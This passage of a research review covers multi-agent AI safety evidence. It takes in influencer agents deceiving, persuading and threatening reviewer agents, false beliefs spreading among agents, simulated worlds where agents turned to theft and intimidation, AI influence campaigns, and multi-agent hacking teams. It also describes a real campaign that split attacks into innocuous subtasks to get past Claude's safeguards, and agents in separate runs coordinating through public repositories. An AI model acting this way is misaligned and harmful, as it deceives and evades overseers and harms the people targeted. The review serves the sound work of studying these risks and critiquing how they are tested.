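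Yet the threats seem to have achieved little. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever threatened anyone in the reviews and won approval in 18% of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its transcripts and also won approval in 18%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in all of their transcripts and did worse, at 13% and 12%. Reviewers who rejected a request after a threat named the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment.

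Approvals after a threat are harder to interpret. Almost all of them came either with the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. In the approval messages, 71 sentences mention the threats or their consequences, but none gives them as a reason to approve. The arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the arguments may have let reviewers give in to threats without appearing to, as states sometimes do to save face. The existing design can't distinguish between these explanations, because each influencer chose its own mix of arguments and threats. An experiment could do so by giving one group of influencers both arguments and threats and another group the same arguments alone.

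Reviewer agents that recognised and ignored open pressure still accepted false statements, so a developer who tests an overseeing agent only with threats would trust it too much.

### How far the results carry over

The effects varied considerably between models. For each capability there were up to 54 combinations of influencer, target and review. The deception prompt produced a statistically significant increase in approvals in 32 of the 53 testable combinations, the persuasion prompt in 29 of 50, and the coercion prompt in 14 of 47. In a few combinations approvals fell. For example, threats from Gemini 3.1 Pro made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less willing to approve in the privacy review. No model was consistently the best persuader across the reviews. The smallest effect that can be reliably detected in a single combination is roughly 13 to 25 points, so many of the combinations without a significant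 result may still have a smaller effect.

A model's persuasiveness depends on its target and on what the target can check, so a developer cannot measure it with a single test. This is a problem for safety frameworks, which generally set thresholds for one model at a time.

These tests also do not address the threat that the frameworks call persuasion, which is the large-scale manipulation of people. An argument that persuades a compliance agent may not persuade a voter, or vice versa. The three reviews are more relevant to loss of control, in which an AI system gets past the checks meant to contain it, because those checks increasingly include other AI systems. However, the influencers had explicit orders, so the results show what a badly motivated agent could do, but not how often one would occur. The researchers also did not control for whether the models recognised the situation as a test.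 A model that did might behave better than usual, or worse because nothing real was at stake.

### Redirecting a colleague's research

Of the tests, the research forum is the closest to another threat model in the frameworks, the automation of AI research. Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion in it. A language model read the forum and the target's whole session, then scored from 0 to 1 how far the target's final direction had shifted towards the one the influencer favoured. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a pivot. Some targets shift that way anyway, and the baseline runs measure how often.

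The instruction to persuade raised the share of pivots by 21.4 percentage points on average. Of the 23 pairings, 12 showed a significant increase and none a significant decrease. As influencers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast produced large increases against at least two of the three targets, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller OpenAI models had little or no detectable effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself, the share of pivots rose by more than 62 points. This pairing matters because a laboratory that automates its research may well run many copies of one model.

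Unlike a reviewer, the target in this task had no policy to apply and no reason to expect an adversary. Researchers are supposed to change direction when a colleague makes a good case, so a defence that simply made agents stubborn would also make them less useful as a team. The study measured only the change of direction, not how much time the target would have lost over a long project or whether it would have noticed the dead end and turned back. The conversations ran to at most 16 turns. Shorter ones produced much less influence, and longer ones added expense without adding much effect.

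### From pairs to groups

All of these experiments involve two agents, and Smith and colleagues say that their results do not cover influence that cascades or accumulates among many. Pairwise tests are a poor guide to larger groups because the spread of a claim also depends on how many others each agent talks to. Suppose that each agent that accepts a false claim repeats it to k others, and that each of them accepts it with probability p. Each believer then creates pk new believers on average, so the claim tends to spread if pk is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With p = 0.3, the claim tends to die out if each believer tells two others (pk = 0.6) but spread if each tells nine (pk = 2.7).

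In a group, agents may hear a claim from several sources and take the repetition for confirmation, or one sceptical member may check it and warn the rest. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tests whether a group of agents can give another agent a false memory. The group either presents a false consensus or, in a more elaborate version, has five agents with different roles each contribute a piece of misleading evidence. The experimenters either question the target immediately or let it form a lasting memory and question it again later, when it is alone. The delay is useful because an agent that keeps the false belief and takes it into its next task is a bigger problem than one that only goes along with the group for the moment.

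*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) adds a second way for a falsehood to last. Its agents have private memories and also publish articles to a shared web that other agents can search. An agent can write down something false, forget where it came from, and later find an article that appears to confirm it. The researchers switch off individual information channels to see which ones sustain the belief. They also compare measures taken before a false claim spreads with corrections made after agents have accepted it. Earlier work they review suggests that agents can retain and pass on misinformation even when none of them is trying to deceive the others, and that the outcome depends on who is in the group and how it makes decisions.

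### Eight simulated worlds

The largest of these experiments ran for 16 days. According to Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway*, researchers built eight small virtual worlds, each with ten agents that could use tools, talk to one another and keep memories. They then attacked the worlds by planting false information, hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read, and exposing agents' private memories to others. None of the worlds withstood all three attacks.

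In every world where the researchers introduced false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking, and they could then pass it on to others as though it were true. A pairwise test doesn't include this last step. An agent that hears the claim from a neighbour has less reason to be suspicious than the first agent, which heard it from an outsider.

Some agents that encountered hidden instructions recognised the material as dangerous and warned their neighbours, but then kept interacting with it. Some of the instructions ended up in agents' memories. In one case, agents had stored a malicious address and visited it again about 46 hours later, long after an evaluator checking for immediate damage would have concluded that the attack was over. Recognising a danger and avoiding it are evidently separate skills for these agents, so a test that only asked them to identify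 the danger would have missed the failure.

*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports on a 16-day trial by the startup Emergence that included phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without verifying it and voted to "kill" another agent. The experiment appears to be Emergence World 2, a simulation the company released in September 2026. Barkley counts seven worlds, each run by different models. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* reports eight worlds of ten agents each and names seven models, so the eighth world may have used a mixture of models, as in the company's previous experiment.

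The experiment described earlier placed ten agents in each of five worlds for 15 days. In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, Emergence reports that agents based on Claude committed no recorded violence when they had a world to themselves, but turned to intimidation and theft in a world they shared with agents built on other models. Both worlds had the same rules, which prohibited theft. Unlike all the coercion in the office experiments, this coercion was unprompted. If the result is reliable, testing a model only among copies of itself could make it look safer than it is.

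One mixed world is weak evidence for that, however, because ten agents who live together for two weeks influence each other constantly and so are not ten independent observations. A single early theft could provoke others, and a second run with the same models might go differently. The later experiment, with 80 agents in eight worlds, has the same weakness. Researchers would need to run each kind of world many times to estimate how often false information takes hold. They would also need worlds where agents receive the same false information but cannot talk to one another, to find out how much the agents' conversations contributed. The press reports describe neither repeated runs nor such a comparison. They also give no figures for how many agents believed the false information or how many had heard it from another agent, so it is impossible to estimate anything like the simple model's pk.

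Emergence also has a financial interest in the conclusion. It sells systems for running agents, and its chief executive cites these results to argue that companies need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system stays within its rules. This doesn't make the observations wrong, but independent replication would be more useful than another account of the same run. The company's platform paper, *Emergence World* (2026), lists reasonable things for a replication to measure, including whether a compromise spreads from one agent to others, how the population detects it and recovers, and where the tipping points lie.

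## Influence campaigns run by groups of agents

Safety frameworks that cover persuasion address the manipulation of people. The usual method is an influence campaign, in which someone runs many social media accounts that pose as ordinary users and push the same message. Troll farms and simple bots did this long before language models could. Because these campaigns use many accounts, persuasion seems a natural threat model to test with several agents. Researchers have run such tests, but mostly with other models simulating the public. The best evidence on how AI persuades real people comes from conversations with one AI at a time.

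### What a group could add to one persuader

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could manipulate opinion faster and more cheaply than human operators can. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied voices, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. A central node may synchronise the agents, so the term also covers orchestrated teams.

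One of the main concerns about these campaigns is false consensus. Agreement among strangers is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 4), and each person who independently repeats it doubles those odds. If five people do so, the odds are multiplied by 2^5 = 32 and become 8 to 1, or 89%. If one operator controls all five accounts, they should count as at most one person, which raises the odds to no more than 1 to 2, or 33%.

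A group can also divide the work, with some agents looking for receptive communities while others write or like posts. It can try many versions of a message at once and spread whichever works best. But a single agent that controls many accounts could do all this too, so a test has to show that separate agents do it better.

There are also reasons to doubt that such campaigns change many minds. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They take this to illustrate the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. But cheaper posts don't help a campaign unless they reach new readers, so the agents would also have to win followers outside the small audience that already sees such material. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend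 on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and that people may retreat to smaller communities or verified news outlets.

### Ten operators and forty readers

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated an influence campaign on a Twitter-like network of 50 agents. Ten of the agents were operators who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B.

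The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of 50 rounds each. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent merged into a joint strategy.

| Outcome | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
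| Operators' re-shares that went to fellow operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Average size of the cascade from an operator's post | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

A cascade is a post together with the re-shares and comments that descend from it. Because every condition had ten operators, the first condition is a reasonable baseline for the value of coordination, although the joint strategy required extra calls to the model. Coordinated operators got more re-shares, but they didn't reach a more varied audience. The hashtag result appears to count the operators' own posts, and the rise from 42% to 47% could easily be chance, because the share in the first condition had a standard deviation of 19 percentage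 points between runs.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents coordinate almost as much when they merely know who their teammates are as when they plan together. They describe the first condition in the main text as adding only information, but in an appendix they describe its prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination", so the coordination may have been less spontaneous than they suggest. The network was also very favourable to the campaign, since operators made up a fifth of all users. No condition had one agent running all ten accounts, so the experiment cannot show whether the campaign needed ten separate agents.

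### One busy account or a hundred quiet ones

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) came closer to that comparison in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*. Their network had 900 ordinary users and 100 malicious agents that spread false news stories. Most experiments ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. They repeated each experiment ten times and measured how often ordinary users liked, re-shared or commented on the malicious agents' posts.

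In one version, a leader assigned tasks to the malicious agents. In the other, the agents had no leader but could recognise their partners' posts and read their partners' notes on what had worked. The leaderless groups did more harm, both when spreading false news and in a second setting where dishonest sellers manipulated an online marketplace. Ren and colleagues suggest that a common leader made the agents behave too much alike. A 7-billion-parameter model may also be a poor leader, so the result is weak evidence about teams with a leader that are built on today's best models.

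Another experiment varied the number of malicious agents from 1 to 100 while holding their total activity constant. Many less active agents got more engagement than one highly active agent, though each additional agent added less engagement as the group grew. A lone malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation.

This baseline is not matched for reach. Any two users in the network had a 10% chance of being connected, so one malicious account was linked to about 90 of the 900 ordinary users. An ordinary user had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of being linked to at least one of ten malicious accounts, and an almost 100% chance with a hundred. Since the platform favoured posts from accounts that users followed, a hundred agents that ignored one another would probably also have outperformed a single agent. A further experiment provides better evidence for cooperation, because the group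 did less harm when its members could not read one another's notes.

The malicious agents also adapted to countermeasures. When the researchers put warnings on all the agents' posts halfway through, the agents wrote many more new posts and chose their words more carefully. The warnings still slowed the spread considerably, although Ren and colleagues conclude that traditional interventions fail. Their alternative was a detector that identified malicious agents from their behaviour, with accuracy that fell from 94.7% to 91.3% over a run. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged nobody would have correctly classified 90% of the initial population.

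Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, removed the difference in reach between campaigns run by one account and by several. Twelve simulated users discussed a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content, for six rounds. In each round after the first, every user saw five posts, exactly one of which came from an attacker. The attacker posts came either from one account or from four accounts taking turns, so both campaigns made 60 impressions (12 users × 5 rounds).

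The experiment measured how far the users' average opinion moved towards the attackers' side, on a scale from −3 to +3. With four small open models, four accounts moved opinion 0.057 points further than one did (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.125). With three larger variants, four accounts moved it 0.040 points less than one did (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither result shows a reliable advantage for several sources, which fits the suspicion that much of the gain in Ren and colleagues' simulation came from reach. But no user saw two attackers in the same feed, so this was a poor test of false consensus. As Usman and Williamson point out, real campaigns can also use several accounts to reach more people and vary their arguments.

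### What simulated readers cannot show

Tests with simulated readers measure what influences the particular model playing the reader, which can differ from one model to the next. In Usman and Williamson's experiment, seeing a feed of other users' posts made users with the minority view more likely to abandon it, but most of the effect came from one small model, Qwen 3.5 4B.

Engagement is also a weak measure of belief. A user can repeat a hashtag to mock it, and Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that adopting their campaign's hashtag didn't necessarily mean endorsing the campaign. Using a model to judge the reader's position may not help much. In an early stage of Usman and Williamson's work, the ratings from two model judges matched for only 43.6% of positions and differed on the direction of the effect.

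Larger simulations don't solve these problems. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulator that can run a campaign among up to 100,000 agents, from reconnaissance through to evaluation. It compares each campaign with a matched run that has no operators:

lift = (movement towards the campaign's target with operators) − (movement without them).

The comparison run has no campaign, so it can't show whether coordination made the campaign more effective. A model interprets each post that a reader encounters, and a rule that Olejnik and colleagues set beforehand converts this interpretation into a change of belief. The size of the lift therefore depends partly on their assumptions about persuasion, and they do not present it as an estimate of real influence.

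Comparison with real data would make such simulators more credible. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that the case study for an earlier simulator, Y Social, produced plausible discussions but included no comparison with the platform Y Social imitated. A simulator that reproduced posting patterns accurately could still be wrong about what changes people's minds.

### One AI against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with one human or one AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

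In the first two studies, AI shifted attitudes by about 13.9 points compared with the control. Random members of the public shifted them by 4.7 points and elite competitive debaters by 8.3, although the debaters had chosen the issues and had paid time to research them. After coaching that let them practise against the AI, the debaters reached 9.7 points. In a third study, professional canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

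The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

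In a fourth study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects had faded considerably when the researchers contacted participants from the attitude studies again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth study.

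This is much stronger evidence of danger to people than any of the simulations, but it isn't evidence about groups. An operator could run thousands of separate conversations without any of the agents coordinating. More agents could supply more claims to the same person, but one model already writes faster than anyone can read. A group might help more with reaching people or renewing an effect that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion. They also note that their conditions, paid participants and a median conversation of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

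### People among several agents

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) compared people's discussions with one, three and five agents. The share of participants who reported feeling pressure rose from 3% to 12% to 20%, but these were only one, four and six people. On topics where the agents already agreed with the participant, the share who found the arguments convincing did not rise (58%, 54% and 50%). This is some evidence that additional agents influence people through their wish to belong rather than through better arguments, as would be expected with false consensus.

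*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI agents influence people without a campaign. Participants repeatedly paired up at random and described the same abstract shape, aiming to converge on a shared description over 40 rounds. The researchers varied the share of AI agents from zero to 75%. Once agents made up a third of the group, people adopted the agents' wording more than the agents adopted people's. At that point, agents contributed 60.7% of the words in the final descriptions.

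Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents' similarity. The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so they formed a stable cluster for others to join. Agents built on one model could therefore create an apparent consensus without planning it. But people have little reason to defend their description of a shape, and they may resist much more when the subject is immigration or a vaccine. A campaign could also expect its agents to make up far less than a third of the participants on a large public platform, although they might reach that share in a small forum or group chat.

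### Anthropic's test of a whole campaign

Anthropic tests whether its models can run an influence campaign from start to finish. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a simulated environment with several social media platforms, where the model must obtain accounts, post, track results and keep a campaign going for several weeks. Creating an account requires a phone number and an email address, and the platforms ban accounts and limit how often an account can post. The operator may also change the campaign's objective partway through.

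In one scenario, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it finds demographic divisions and tries to inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group. Harder levels require more personas, more platforms and a longer campaign. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score out of 32 at the hardest level.

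Anthropic tested versions of its models with reduced safety training to measure capability rather than willingness to help. This version of Opus 5 scored 23.5 for voter suppression and 26.0 for polarisation, compared with 21.0 and 24.0 for Opus 4.8. The fully trained models refused both tasks. Despite these fairly high scores, Anthropic judges that Opus 5 would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign. It doesn't say what score would change that judgement, so outsiders can't check how the judgement follows from the results.

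The system card describes one model running all the personas and mentions no second agent, so the test appears to involve a single agent. A real operator might well use the same setup, but the test doesn't show whether a team of agents could run a larger or more convincing campaign. The score measures how well the model executes the campaign, not how persuasive the campaign is. Anthropic could probably add a multi-agent version fairly easily, since the same system card reports tests of groups of agents on web search and programming.

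Anthropic reports the campaign results under "agentic safety", outside the chapter on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind's safety framework does list persuasion. OpenAI covers manipulation only in its Frontier Governance Framework, so its Preparedness Framework has no persuasion threshold for a group of agents to cross.

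## Cyber offence with planned teams of agents

An attacker breaking into a computer system explores the target and tries one kind of weakness after another, and many of these attempts fail. Early language-model agents were poor at this because records of failed attempts filled the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and because the agents had difficulty backtracking. From 2024, researchers divided the work among several agents. Their work tests groups of agents directly on cyber offence, but the 2025 survey listed none of these experiments.

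### A planner and its specialists

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, built a three-level team of agents. A planning agent explores a website and decides what to look for and where. A manager then picks from six specialists, most of which focus on one class of flaw. The manager also reads the results of earlier attempts, so it can send a specialist back with narrower instructions.

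The test used 14 flaws in real web software, which the researchers reproduced in an isolated environment. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the people running the software don't know about. All 14 flaws already had entries in a public database, so here the term means only that the agents received no description of the flaw. The entries were dated after the stated end of GPT-4's training data. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues used a single GPT-4 agent from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, the agent exploited 87% of 15 flaws when it had a description of each, and 7% when it didn't.

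The table shows how each arrangement did on GPT-4. The approximate figures follow from ratios that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Arrangement | Success per attempt | At least one success in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Team with one generic agent in place of the specialists | about 9% | about 21% |
| Team without reference documents | about 9% | about 34% |
| Specialists called at random, with no planner | about 1% | about 7% |
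| Single agent | about 4% | about 21% |

If each arrangement made five attempts at each flaw, the middle column corresponds to about 13 successes in 70 attempts for the full team, 3 for the single agent and 1 for the specialists without a planner. Two open-source vulnerability scanners exploited none of the flaws, and the full team also exploited none when it ran on Llama 3.1 405B or Qwen 2.5 72B instead of GPT-4.

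The right-hand column is fairly close to a matched baseline, because five attempts cost roughly the same for the team and the single agent. The team's attempts cost $4.39 each on average, and the single agent's cost $3.52 in the earlier study, where it had the descriptions. With five attempts, the team exploited about six flaws and the single agent about three. The difference is large, but the sample is very small.

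Teamwork explains only part of this difference. Each specialist had five or six documents about its class of flaw, which a single agent could also read, and removing the documents halved the success rate per attempt. Without direction, the specialists did worse than one agent, so adding agents was not enough on its own.

*D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design for capture-the-flag challenges. One agent explores the challenge and writes the opening prompt for a planner, which then assigns one task at a time. Each task goes to a new executor with an empty history, which does the work and returns a summary, so the planner sees the results without the intermediate steps.

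The team attempted 290 challenges from three collections, and its agents could spend a combined $3 on each challenge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team solved 19% of the largest collection, compared with 13.5% for EnIGMA, the best earlier system. With GPT-4o, the team solved 10.5% of that collection and EnIGMA solved 9.5%, and the team did no better than EnIGMA on the other two collections.

EnIGMA differs from the team in its tools and prompts as well as in its number of agents. Udeshi and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by removing the planner and letting one executor attempt the whole challenge. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cut the number of solved challenges in the largest collection from 38 to 28 out of 200. Both versions had the same $3 limit, but resources were still unequal in practice because the lone executor had to stop after 100 rounds, while the planner could keep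 starting new executors. Restarting the lone executor until it reached the $3 limit would have made the comparison fairer.

The planner also couldn't make up for weak executors. When the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku carried out the tasks, the team solved 13% of the largest collection, the same as a basic single agent running on Sonnet.

Only about a quarter of the papers surveyed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) report ablation studies, which remove one component of a system to see what it contributes.

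### Thirteen hacking systems on one model

These models are long out of date, and newer ones may need less help with planning. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open-source hacking systems using DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, a more recent model. Each system attempted 22 web challenges twice, with harder challenges worth more points, for a maximum score of 130. The baselines were two ordinary coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with simple prompts.

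Multi-agent systems took the first two places, with 88 and 83 points, but three of the top six systems were single agents. The two coding agents scored 72 and 69, higher than nine of the 13 specialised systems.

In CTFSOLVER, the winner, one agent explores the website and suggests lines of attack, then several others work separately on different suggestions until one of them succeeds. Peng and colleagues consider this closer to independent agents running in parallel than to close collaboration. Much of CTFSOLVER's success could come from making more attempts in more directions.

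The agents in the runner-up, LuaN1ao, share far more information through a common record of tasks and findings that they all read and update. This seems to have prevented the misunderstandings that held back weaker teams. In one of those teams, three planners gave the same executor conflicting advice. In another, the executor reported so little about its failures that the planner kept assigning nearly the same task.

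The comparison can't show whether teams are better, because most systems kept their own limits on how long they could work, and those limits differed. The labels were also unreliable, since two of the systems that Peng and colleagues counted as single agents had extra agents in their design but never called them. Every challenge was a web application small enough for one agent to keep track of the whole problem, so a team may be more useful on a large network.

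### Forty-five agents with a forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents searching for software flaws without a planner. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a shared forum and the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned a fixed section of code.

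With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities in 27 million tokens and the independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million. That is 9.9 per million tokens against 3.2, which makes the swarm look three times as efficient. However, roughly half of its finds lay outside the core directories of the projects, and the independent agents had instructions to search only those directories. If the swarm found about 133 vulnerabilities in the core code, its rate there was

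133 / 27 ≈ 4.9 per million tokens.

Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on this basis. The evidence is compatible with that, because 21 finds are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If vulnerabilities are found independently and at a steady rate, 21 finds in 6.5 million tokens give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens.

The evidence is also compatible with a large advantage for the swarm. The rate of 4.9 for the core code is based on every token the swarm used, including those it used to search elsewhere. If half the tokens went on the core code, the swarm's rate there was 9.9.

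The unequal budgets also complicate the comparison. The swarm kept finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate over 27 million tokens. The independent agents stopped much earlier, and if the easiest vulnerabilities are found first, a longer search would have lowered their average rate. On the other hand, Anthropic's chart counts tokens sampled, which normally means only the text that models write. If so, the swarm's total excludes any posts that each agent read from the 44 others.

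Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens and found nine vulnerabilities that the swarm missed. At its constant rate, the swarm would have found about 64 more with the same number of tokens.

A swarm built on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities, so a forum does not make up for a less capable model. The GPT-4 experiments support the same conclusion, since the team of specialists achieved nothing when it ran on weaker models.

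### What a fairer test would need

Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that 45 agents can search productively without a leader. It only weakly supports the claim that communication made them productive, because the two groups also differed in where they could search and how long they ran.

The most useful control would be 45 agents with the same prompt, freedom and number of tokens, but no forum. These agents might well duplicate a lot of work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a shared software project, and copies of one model may be just as likely to choose the same files to search.

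If the forum helps mainly by preventing this duplication, a short script could do the same more simply by assigning each agent a different part of the code. A second control should therefore use such a script and cover all the code, including the parts that the original independent agents had to ignore. Anthropic observed agents in the swarm building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of vulnerability, and it predicts that such coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search. A gain over both controls would be much stronger evidence for this prediction.

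The comparison should count the tokens agents read as well as those they write. It should also run each arrangement several times, because agents that share a forum are not independent observations.

The findings need checking by people who don't know which group produced them. Anthropic did something similar for a larger scan of more than 1,000 projects. According to Help Net Security, in *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*, the company and six outside firms assessed 1,752 findings that the scan had rated high or critical, and confirmed more than 90%. For the swarm, Anthropic mentions only peer review by the agents and the arbiter's decision. If the agents and the arbiter all run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes.

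Even a fairer search for flaws would test only one part of cyber offence. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, takes the result to show that swarms and individual agents find similar numbers of vulnerabilities per token. He expects groups to help more in real attacks, because agents working in parallel can do more before defenders respond, and because one agent's discovery may help another combine several weaknesses. Independent agents would also have the first advantage, but probably not the second. Anthropic's experiment measures neither advantage, because it has no defenders and counts vulnerabilities individually.

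### GTG-1002: an orchestrated team in real use

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real-world operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

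The group used Claude both to coordinate the attacks and to carry them out. An orchestrating system broke each attack into small technical tasks, passed them to sub-agents, collected the results and decided what to do next. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

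Like other real incidents, the campaign has no baseline, so nobody knows how many organisations the same group would have breached with one agent, or with several agents that never exchanged results. The account also comes from Anthropic, which made the model the attackers used and could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude.

In the campaign, dividing the work among sub-agents helped the attackers get around Claude's safeguards. Each small task looked legitimate on its own, so sub-agents could contribute to an attack without seeing its purpose. This advantage is separate from any effect on skill, and the experiments on hacking systems don't measure it. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed against this kind of division.

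A test of this advantage would need to leave the model's normal safeguards on. Evaluators could give the same prohibited objective to a single agent and to a team that divides the work, then compare how much each completes before a refusal or a monitor stops it. Tests on models with reduced safeguards can measure a team's skill, but not whether dividing the work helps it get past those safeguards.

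Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Peng and colleagues found the same problem in their test, where 8 of the 13 systems mistook something else for the flag in at least one challenge. False reports could do more damage in a team, because a planner that acts on one may misdirect several other agents. But a team can also assign an agent to check results, as Anthropic's swarm did, so it is unclear whether teams make this problem better or worse.

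### Standard cyber evaluations run one agent

Developers' and governments' tests of new models rarely involve teams of agents. Anderson reviewed the multi-agent content of system cards in August 2026 and found very little. He names only Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and the basic capability tests of web search and programming in the Claude Opus 5 card. If his review is complete, every cyber benchmark in current system cards tests a single agent.

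The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI runs a range called The Last Ones. Each model makes five independent attempts, and in each attempt one agent works through up to 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes six testing methods, from automatically graded questions to studies with human participants, and none of them tests groups of agents.

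Some commercial coding agents can start sub-agents, so the label "one agent" can be imprecise. Peng and colleagues classed such products as single agents unless the system explicitly defined others, because outsiders can't see everything that happens inside them. An evaluator could remove the ambiguity by stating whether the agent could start sub-agents and whether it did.

AISI could test a team on its existing range by letting several agents share the 100 million tokens that one agent now receives, and comparing how many of the 32 steps the team and the single agent complete. The single agent should be able to use all its tokens on one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as large programming problems. A network is also a lasting environment, so comparing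 the team only with a set of short attempts might understate what a single agent can do with the same budget.

The existing ranges may already be too easy to show whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of AISI's ranges from end to end. If one agent can finish the whole attack, a team can't complete more steps, although it might finish sooner or succeed more reliably. Evaluators would learn more from a larger network with active defenders, where speed and the division of work are more likely to matter.

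Agents in separate runs can also coordinate with each other. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times in July 2026, apparently with a single agent in each run. According to Anderson, some of these agents used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, much as OpenAI's agents had coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face.

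## Cyber tests in which agents coordinated without being asked

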